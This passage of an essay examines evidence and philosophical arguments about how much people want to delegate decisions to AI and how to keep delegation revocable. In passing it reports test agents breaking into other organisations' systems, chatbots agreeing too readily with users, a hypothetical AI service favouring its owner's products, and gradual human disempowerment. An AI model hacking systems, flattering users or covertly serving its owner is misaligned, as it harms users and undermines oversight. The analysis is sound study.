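The researchers conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps authority over the important decisions. Their evidence that people want to keep this authority is thin. Respondents who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task described in their own words how it should do so. Of the 2,156 usable answers, 66% asked the AI to help, guide or suggest, and 48% asked it to do the task itself. About 26% asked for both, so roughly 22% wanted the AI to do the task and did not ask for help or collaboration. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. One of them wanted an agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

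The 8.8% probably underestimates how many people want the last word. The question was about how the AI should do the task, and someone who assumes she can always cancel an appointment may see no need to mention a veto. Those who wanted the AI to do nothing, and who may care most about control, also had no reason to answer. Still, many answers seem to come from people who want to be rid of a chore. For scheduling appointments, 77% asked the AI to do the task, while for support in emotional distress, 92% asked for help or collaboration.

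People seem more protective of their work. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Yijia Shao and colleagues that covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI agents, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts thought technically necessary. This is weak evidence about whether people enjoy control, since workers who don't enjoy it still have a good reason to keep some tasks: someone who hands over all her tasks may lose her job. But it suggests that employers who automate as much as experts think possible will often go further than their staff would like.

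### Algorithm aversion and its opposite

Before chatbots, much of the research on relying on machines was about predictions and judgements. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it still outperformed humans, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found, by contrast, that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, which fits the low figures for emotional support in the 2026 survey.

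Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people will use a superior algorithm if they can adjust its prediction slightly. Small adjustments can't improve a forecast much, so the hope of a better result is not a very convincing explanation. Having a small say may be enough to make people hand over most of a decision.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Candrian and Scherer that compared delegating to AI with delegating to humans. People facing a possible loss are more willing to delegate to AI because they see it as having no selfish motives, and therefore as less risky and easier to control than a human delegate. This is especially so when there is a clear standard for a correct decision. The finding seems to conflict with the French and Japanese experiments, in which people paid about as much to keep control from a computer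 program as from a person. One difference is that the program in those experiments chose its effort at random, so participants had no reason to expect it to perform well.

People may also be growing more willing to delegate as AI improves, as they did in recent studies cited by Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. Participants were most inclined to hand over difficult tasks when they trusted the AI.

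### Adviser or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment on negotiations between several people, who could use AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that took over completely. The adviser was the most popular, preferred by 44% of participants. Only 19% preferred the delegate, though it produced the highest welfare gains. People who preferred the adviser wrote things like "I still have full control", and those who preferred the delegate mentioned being spared the mental effort.

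Calling this gap a control premium, as the researchers do, is a generous reading. In the laboratory games in Zurich, the experimenters ruled out beliefs about the agent as an explanation. Here, participants may not have realised that the delegate would do best, and the researchers acknowledge that showing people its performance could settle that question. Some participants rejected AI altogether, and one explained, "I don't trust AI bots", which is a view about V(delegate). If some of the gains went to the other negotiators, a participant who kept the decision also gave up less of her own money than it appears from the figures.

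Nargund and colleagues studied how people divide a decision with an AI. They had 21 members of a chess club play a game in which, on each move, one partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the other decides which knight to move and where. Before each turn, the player chose a role and the AI took the other. The AI played like an ordinary club player, with human-like mistakes, and players didn't know how strong it was.

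Across more than 1,100 decisions, players mostly stayed in the role they already had. Their next moves after a switch tended to be worse, perhaps because they switched when the position was difficult. In interviews, many players said they felt more in control when they named the piece, even though the AI then made the move. They cared about setting the direction of the game, whereas most survey questions treat the final decision as the one that matters. Someone who tells an agent to find her a cheap week in Greece may feel in charge for the same reason, even if the agent picks the island. But the players were young and mostly male, and a chess club probably attracts people who like making decisions.

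### Following a chatbot's advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial at the UK's AI Security Institute to find out what people do with advice from a chatbot. Most of the 2,302 UK participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

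The figure is less striking when compared with the control group's, since 59.5% of the people who had chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the AI's advice. The comparison is imperfect because trying a new recipe is easier than having a difficult talk with a partner. But the control group's answers suggest that many people will say they followed advice when a researcher asks, and nobody checked what participants had actually done.

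Participants seemed no more cautious when the stakes were higher. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of people said they had followed even the highest-stakes advice. Participants were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so they weren't only using the chatbot to confirm existing plans. When the chatbot had their personal details, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't.

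The people in this trial took advice but didn't delegate. They had two weeks to think about it, and about a quarter ignored it. If they would have followed bad advice too, we could reasonably say they had handed over the decision, but we can't tell from the trial whether they would have. Most of them probably received sensible suggestions, because the AI rarely gave potentially harmful advice and a safety filter removed it when it did. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI justified badly, so at least some people judge advice before following it.

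Following the advice brought no lasting benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up the groups did not differ. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who were ready to make a change were more likely to follow advice and would have felt better anyway.

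A study of a single conversation may reveal little about people who ask a chatbot for advice every day. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. Participants' views of its competence and usefulness changed over the week, mostly because of repeated use rather than the model knowing more about them. Asking the AI for advice also affected how willing they said they were to seek advice from other people.

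### Conversations in which people may cede their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people who rely on AI more heavily than this. They used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They checked for signs that a conversation could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. Only the last two involve handing a judgement or decision over to the AI. On their scale for actions, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, regularly asking "what should I do" is moderate, and outsourcing many decisions in different parts of life is severe.

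Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The most common was severe potential for false beliefs, at 0.076%. Moderate cases were more frequent. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some of the relationship conversations, users repeatedly asked "what should I say" and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word.

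The one-in-a-thousand figure is not the share of people who delegate decisions to AI. It excludes someone who lets a chatbot choose her phone contract, because no important value is involved. Since the researchers judged each conversation separately, a person who asks for one decision a day in a new chat would probably look like someone who occasionally wants a second opinion. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring isn't harmful in itself, as when children follow their parents or adults freely put themselves under someone's authority. They count it as harm when a user ends up with beliefs, judgements or actions that she wouldn't endorse.

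In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this might be because short-term ratings are a weak guide to what is good for people, but that it could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

The ratings are weak evidence for such a desire. The pattern held for conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, but the usual problem there was an AI that agreed too readily with what they already thought, and people who enjoy being told they are right aren't deferring to anyone. The finding is more relevant when users handed over decisions, but they may like a ready-made message to a boyfriend because it is convenient, and they rate it before they know how he will reply. Some users later regretted sending such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers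 found signs that people had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, but this may be an undercount because few people would return to a chatbot to report it.

### AI in medical decisions

The evidence so far suggests that patients who want the doctor to decide because the doctor knows more would not be equally happy to leave the decision to an AI that knows more still. A 2019 paper by Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that people resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect what is unique about their case. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, scenario-based surveys also show that people accept medical AI more readily when it assists a professional than when it replaces one. In that paper's own survey, people wanted the AI to do the whole task in only 10% of answers about medicine and physical health. One respondent, considering how to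 adjust the management of a medical condition, wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac University poll from spring 2026 in which 20% of Americans said they sought medical advice from AI. Only 21% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time. The poll doesn't show how many of those who sought advice would let an AI choose their treatment, and a person who checks her symptoms with a chatbot may do so to have more of a say when she sees her doctor.

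End-of-life care is a special case because a patient who has lost the capacity to decide must rely on a delegate and can't overrule one. Sim and colleagues, based in Singapore, built a system that could act as a patient's proxy in decisions about resuscitation. They ran workshops with 15 people aged 40 or over, most of whom had experienced life-limiting illness themselves or in their families. Six couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them, so their alternative to an AI might be a stranger.

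Each participant told the system about her preferences and then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives disagreed about what to do. Participants agreed with the system's decision 86.7% of the time, or in 65 of 75 cases if everyone completed all five. Sim and colleagues cite research showing that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. This comparison favors the AI because participants had described their preferences to it shortly before, while a relative may have to rely on a conversation from years ago.

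Participants disagreed about what such a system should be allowed to do. Some wanted it only to help them think through their wishes or to explain the situations they might face. Others imagined it defending their wishes in a family dispute, or acting as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. Requiring approval brings back a human delegate, who could overrule the patient's recorded wishes as human proxies sometimes do now, but it also offers protection if the system has misunderstood her, since by then she can't correct it. The study had only 15 volunteers, too few to show how common any of these views is.

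### After the security incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Polls since then have found a good deal of anxiety about AI, but most don't cover what people would hand over to it. In a September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet very few wanted to stop AI development completely.

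In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Among those under 50, 67% did. Respondents may have been thinking mainly of other people, since 50% said AI was good for them personally but only 42% said it was good for society.

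The most direct evidence comes from an October survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention and so benefits from worries about fraud. According to The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task. That seems too high, because 27% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had never used AI, so nearly everyone who had tried it would have to use an agent weekly. Many respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots as agents.

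Many people were reluctant to let AI agents handle their money. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details to complete a purchase they had asked for, with the share ranging from 34% of millennials to 65% of baby boomers. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent. Since people would have requested the purchase themselves, their discomfort is more likely to be about fraud or error than about losing the decision. The survey gives no comparable figures from before the summer's incidents, so it doesn't show whether they made people more wary.

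When SEON asked respondents what would make them trust agents more, 50% chose human support when something goes wrong, 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes, and 23% said nothing would. Being able to reverse mistakes is part of what makes delegation revocable, and it would help the woman whose agent booked the wrong island if she noticed in time.

Of the 885 respondents who gave an opinion on who should be responsible for a fraudulent transaction that an AI agent completed, 65% named the company behind the agent and 14% named themselves. People might be readier to blame themselves for a poor choice, such as a bad holiday, than for a stolen card number. But if users expect the company to pay when things go wrong, they have less reason to check what the agent is doing.

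## Whether a wish to delegate counts against the value of control

Someone who thinks people make too much of control could argue as follows.

1. If control were valuable in itself, people would pay for it.
2. Many people pay to be rid of it.
3. So control has little value in itself.
4. So capable AI systems may take our decisions over.

The claim that many people pay to be rid of control is only partly true. The average control premium was positive in most of the laboratory games. However, a minority of participants had a negative one, and half of Freer and colleagues' participants delegated a bet that no delegate could improve. Patients and savers who leave decisions to others mostly pay nothing extra, and many clients of financial advisers think they are buying expertise. The rest of the argument depends more on what we mean by value.

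### Whether people pay for what is valuable

People who will pay little for something often don't want it much, but it may still be good for them, as regular check-ups are. In *Autonomy and Options*, Stephen Wall assumes that living autonomously makes a person better off in at least one respect whether or not she cares about it. He adds that most people don't make living this way a goal. If he is right, we should expect many people to pay little for control even though it is good for them. But then no experiment could count against the value of control, so his assumption needs support from somewhere else.

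Some philosophers doubt the value of choice for reasons unrelated to what people pay. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, five conditions should hold, and that these lead to a paradox. One condition is that a set of options offers some valuable freedom whenever rational people could disagree about which option is best. But his argument concerns the freedom that a set of options provides, and someone could deny that this freedom is valuable for its own sake and still care who makes the decision.

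The philosopher T. M. Scanlon takes a middle position in *The Significance of Choice*, lectures he gave in the 1980s. In his view, a choice's value to a person is the value she should give it, given her own aims and abilities, even if she actually values it more or less. A patient who wrongly thinks she can't understand her treatment options will undervalue the chance to choose, and we can say so without appealing to anyone else's values. Her preferences are still evidence of the choice's value to her, but they aren't conclusive.

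People who value control may still pay to avoid it, because effort, fear or ignorance can outweigh that value. Suppose a woman values choosing her own insurance policy at $10, apart from the result, but comparing policies costs her the equivalent of $30 in time and bother. If a broker would choose equally well, she will pay up to $20 to have him do it. If an AI system set out the policies so clearly that comparing them cost her only $5, she would instead pay up to $5 to make the choice herself. The same technology could decide for her or make deciding easier, and we can't tell which she would prefer just because she used to pay a broker.

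A defender of the original argument could answer that a value this easily outweighed is no reason to restrict AI. That seems right for insurance policies, but the value of choosing varies a great deal between decisions. Scanlon wants to pick his own furniture even though a decorator might do better, and he cares more about choosing his own career and how to live. The experiments measured how much people value choice in tasks involving shapes, lotteries and quiz bets, so they can't show how much people would give up to choose a career.

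### Wanting the right without the work

A diner who tells a friend "you order for me" has used her authority over her dinner, so her delegating may show only that she values the right to decide but not the work of deciding. Scanlon's account of why choices matter helps to separate the two by describing three kinds of value. Instrumental and demonstrative value can sometimes favour delegation, but symbolic value is a reason to decide for oneself.

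- Instrumental value: choosing from a menu usually gets him a meal he likes. At an exotic restaurant, though, he may eat better if his more sophisticated friends order.
- Demonstrative value: he wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, though she would make a better choice, because the present then reflects his feelings about her. For similar reasons, he might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, since the result would seem to reflect how he weighs merit against loyalty.
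- Symbolic value: where people normally choose for themselves, not having the choice implies that he is less competent than others. He might order his own dinner to avoid displaying his ignorance of food.

Tom Walker's *Value of choice* (2020) applies the idea of symbolic value to medicine. A patient who is denied a choice that others would get learns that the staff see her as less competent or less important. But a patient who is offered the choice and asks her doctor or daughter to make it has not been wronged in this way, because only the opportunity to choose has symbolic value. This fits the finding that many American patients wanted to be offered choices but preferred to leave the final decision to the doctor. Walker contrasts this with the view that choosing matters because it is how people make their lives their own. On that view, doctors should arguably insist that patients decide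 even when they would rather not.

In *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), an essay first published in 1982, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that an extra option can make you worse off even if you don't take it. If so, some people may have no reason to want a right they wouldn't use. One of his examples is prenatal testing. Once parents can learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome and can legally end the pregnancy, having the child becomes more a matter of choice. Parents who would have had the child anyway may now have to justify themselves to relatives, and so may parents who refuse the test.

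It can be reasonable to want to lose the right to decide altogether, as Bodin's king did when he left unpopular judgments to the courts. So not everyone who delegates wants to keep that right. But people like him want to escape what comes with the right, such as blame, and might value deciding if nobody could blame them.

### When someone else discounts a wish to delegate

Another reply is that people may want to delegate because their options are poor or their confidence is low. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has narrowed to fit what seems possible, as when Aesop's fox decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Some patients in earlier sections fit this description, including those who underrated their ability to understand medical information and the 73-year-old German woman who assumed her doctor would decide anything important. Their deference may be better evidence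 of their circumstances than of the value of control.

This reply is easy to abuse, because almost any wish to delegate could come from low confidence. A researcher who discounts such wishes should be equally suspicious of the wish to decide, since people who insist on deciding may be overconfident, as some of the quiz takers were. It is also somewhat insulting to tell a competent adult that she doesn't really want what she says she wants. Walker criticises doctors who offer patients a choice but act on it only if the patients choose in the approved way. A doctor who accepts a wish to delegate only if the patient is confident and well informed does much the same thing. Sunstein makes a related complaint about forced choosing.

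A researcher can doubt that a patient's wish to delegate shows that control is worthless without being paternalistic, because the doubt alone does not interfere with her. The charge of paternalism applies when someone acts on the doubt, as a hospital does if it refuses to decide for her. So we can give her wish little weight as evidence about the value of control and still do as she asks, perhaps after explaining the options and asking her once more.

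Restricting delegation needs a stronger case. Scanlon thinks a law that limits people's freedom for their own good is likely to seem justified when four things are true:

- The potential loss is very serious.
- People are bad at avoiding it by choosing.
- They lose little by not expressing themselves through the choice.
- The mistake is common enough that the law doesn't mark out any group as inferior.

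A ban on letting an AI agent pick a hotel would not be justified, because a bad hotel is not a serious loss. A limit on how much of a person's savings an agent can move in a day might be.

Even if control had no value in itself, it would not follow that AI systems may take over people's decisions. Someone who doesn't care what she has for lunch still hasn't authorised a stranger to order it. The evidence about delegation could at most justify letting AI systems make the decisions that people hand to them, and people who prefer to decide for themselves would still do so.

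### Delegation that nobody can take back

John Stuart Mill thought there are limits to what people may hand over to others. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that we should leave people alone in their own affairs partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that the person finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who sells himself into slavery makes one free choice that gives up all later ones, so his remaining a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free".

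The same reasoning supports revocable delegation. If an investor can dismiss her manager every month but keeps him, we have continuing evidence that the arrangement suits her. Research on defaults weakens this evidence by showing that people also stay with things they never wanted. But her staying is still better evidence than we could get from an investor who cannot leave.

Mill thought his reasons applied much more widely. He suggested that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from any contract except those about "money or money's worth". He also reports the view of the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt that engagements involving personal services should never bind people beyond a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring the wish to. Mill adds that someone who has led others to rely on him has moral obligations to them even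 if the law lets him withdraw. On these terms, a person could sign a binding contract for an AI system to run her pension for thirty years, but not one that let it decide for thirty years where she lives and whom she sees.

Critics have challenged the argument even in its clearest case, slavery contracts. In *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003), the philosopher Stephen Kershnar argues that people can waive the right not to be enslaved, as they can other rights, and that someone who does so isn't necessarily irrational or acting involuntarily. He thinks the law ought to permit slavery contracts because there is a general presumption in favour of freedom of contract, though he accepts that the consequences may not be desirable. His conclusion is hard to accept, but it shows that freedom of contract alone doesn't explain what is wrong with such contracts.

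Another difficulty is that many permitted choices, such as emigrating, having an irreversible operation or becoming a parent, close off later ones. In a passage that Andrew Sneddon quotes, Dworkin gives a more flexible reason for refusing to enforce slavery contracts, which is the need to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices. This can be a matter of degree, so the case for interfering grows with the amount of future choice at stake, but it doesn't settle how much must be at stake to justify interfering. According to a summary of Dworkin's *Paternalism*, Mill's utilitarian argument creates only a presumption against interfering with people for their own good, and even his argument from the absolute value of free choice allows some interference.

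People can also have good reasons to bind themselves. A gambler may ask a casino to refuse her entry for a year, but the ban would help her little if she could cancel it at the door. Humboldt's time limit deals with this case well, because it lets her bind herself for a year and then reconsider.

### Unchecked power and kind masters

Frank Lovett explains in *Mill on consensual domination* that Mill understood liberty as the absence of interference by others. On that understanding, a slave whose master never gives him an order seems to be free, which makes it harder to explain what he lost by selling himself. The philosopher Philip Pettit explains the loss in *Republicanism* (1997) by holding that a person is unfree, or dominated, when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, even if they never use it. The slave of a kind master still has to hope that the master stays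 kind, and may flatter him to keep him that way.

Someone who lets one AI service handle her money, letters and medical appointments may be in a milder version of this position. The service may act in her interests for years, but she still depends on the company's goodwill if the company can change overnight how the service makes decisions, and she could neither detect the change nor easily leave.

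Her agreement makes the arrangement very different from one that the company forced on her, but the company's power continues after she consents. Pettit thinks power is acceptable when people can contest it effectively at any time, and that having once agreed to it isn't enough. A customer who can see what the service does and switch easily is hardly dominated. A customer who signed the same form is more exposed if only that service can read her records and accounts.

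Defenders of the older view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that power over someone reduces her freedom only to the extent that interference is probable. A company that would lose most of its customers by abusing them may be very unlikely to do so. Both sides can agree on much of the practical advice, because transparency and easy exit make abuse less likely and easier to contest. They disagree more about a reliably benevolent provider whose customers cannot easily leave, which seems harmless if only the probability of interference matters.

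Accountability can also act as a check when a delegation can't be revoked. A patient under general anaesthetic can't overrule the surgeon, but the surgeon must answer to colleagues and courts afterwards. An AI system that made end-of-life decisions for someone who could no longer speak would need this kind of check, since that person could not take the decision back.

### When everyone delegates

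A way back can disappear even if every contract lets people leave. Suppose 600 people in a town each pay a human tax adviser 100 a year, and she needs 60,000 a year to stay in business. A free AI service of about the same quality appears, and people start to switch. By the time 450 have left, she would have to charge the remaining 150 people 400 each. They would pay at most 300 each, so she closes.

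Later, the AI service begins to favour its owner's products. Everyone would now pay 300 for a human adviser and is free to cancel the AI service, but the adviser would reopen only if at least 200 people returned at the same time. Each person's decision to switch was sensible and revocable, but no individual can reverse the combined effect of those decisions.

People who never switched have lost their adviser too, so it doesn't help to tell them that they needn't take an option they dislike. Dworkin made a similar argument against the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. According to *Dworkin on choice*, a set of course notes (Green, 2012), Rawls reasoned that people who don't want so much liberty can choose not to use it. Dworkin replied that everyone gets the liberty, so a person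 could object to it even if she never uses hers, just as someone who never pollutes still has to live with other people's pollution.

New technology has always put some people out of business, and it is not usually unjust when this happens to a tax adviser. It matters more if the same few companies end up making or shaping decisions in medicine, hiring, investment and government, because their customers then have little power to contest what they do.

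In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of process could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future or something comparably bad. As AI systems outcompete people at more kinds of work, people become less necessary to the economy, culture and other systems, and less able to steer them. This could happen without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI, because existing trends and incentives push in that direction.

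In this account, competition matters more than a wish to delegate. A firm may let AI make its purchasing decisions only because its rivals have, and its staff may have had no say. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects their human members' values poorly, economically important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally in charge.

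*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable, because a society in which millions of people lose work and influence may not remain stable enough to keep building better AI, and its voters may demand a halt first. If so, people might regain control, though perhaps after considerable damage. But this objection doesn't help the town with no tax adviser, because the AI service there only has to be good and cheap enough, and need not improve.

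### Keeping the way back open

If the power to take a decision back is what protects people who delegate, the design of AI agents matters a great deal. Several proposals follow.

- Make the delegation visible. The agent would record what it decided and which options it rejected, and would ask before doing anything it can't undo.
- Limit it. The user would set a budget, a subject and an end date. Following Humboldt, an agent's authority over personal matters could lapse after a year unless she renewed it.
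- Make it reversible. Purchases would have a cancellation period, and users could move their records to another service or to a human adviser.
- Ask people how they wish to decide. For each area of life, the user could ask to decide alone, get advice, approve the agent's choices or leave them to the agent.

Each of these brings back some of the work that people wanted to avoid. Someone who must approve forty steps in booking a holiday might as well book it themselves, so approval makes most sense for the few steps that are expensive or final. Asking people how they want to decide is only a partial solution, as Scanlon notes about giving people choices in general. People differ in how much they value having a choice, and in how much they value "having the choice whether to have the choice". Their answers would also depend on the wording, as they do in surveys of patients, so a service that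 profits from delegation shouldn't be the only one to write the questions.

A more serious objection is that exit rights may weaken if people never use them. Renewing an agent's authority every year could become a formality, and people may lose the ability to manage without the agent. Mill thought that unless citizens are in the habit of managing their common affairs, a free constitution "can neither be worked nor preserved". This was one of his reasons for favouring juries and local government, even where officials might do the job better.

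For Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgement. They don't count it as a loss of power when someone who has satellite navigation can no longer navigate by the stars. Someone who can no longer calculate her tax has probably lost little too, but if she can no longer tell whether her adviser is cheating her, she may never discover that she has a reason to leave.

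People could keep these abilities by making a few decisions a year without help. Requiring this for their own good would be paternalistic, and the burden would fall hardest on those who most dislike deciding. A requirement is easier to justify when other people depend on the ability. Courts can compel jury service because defendants need jurors, whether or not the jurors benefit. A similar argument could support requiring some doctors, officials and engineers to stay in practice at decisions that AI systems normally make.

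By the same reasoning, the town could pay the tax adviser to stay open with almost no clients. This would cost each of the 600 residents 100 a year, the amount they saved by leaving her, and each would rather the others paid.
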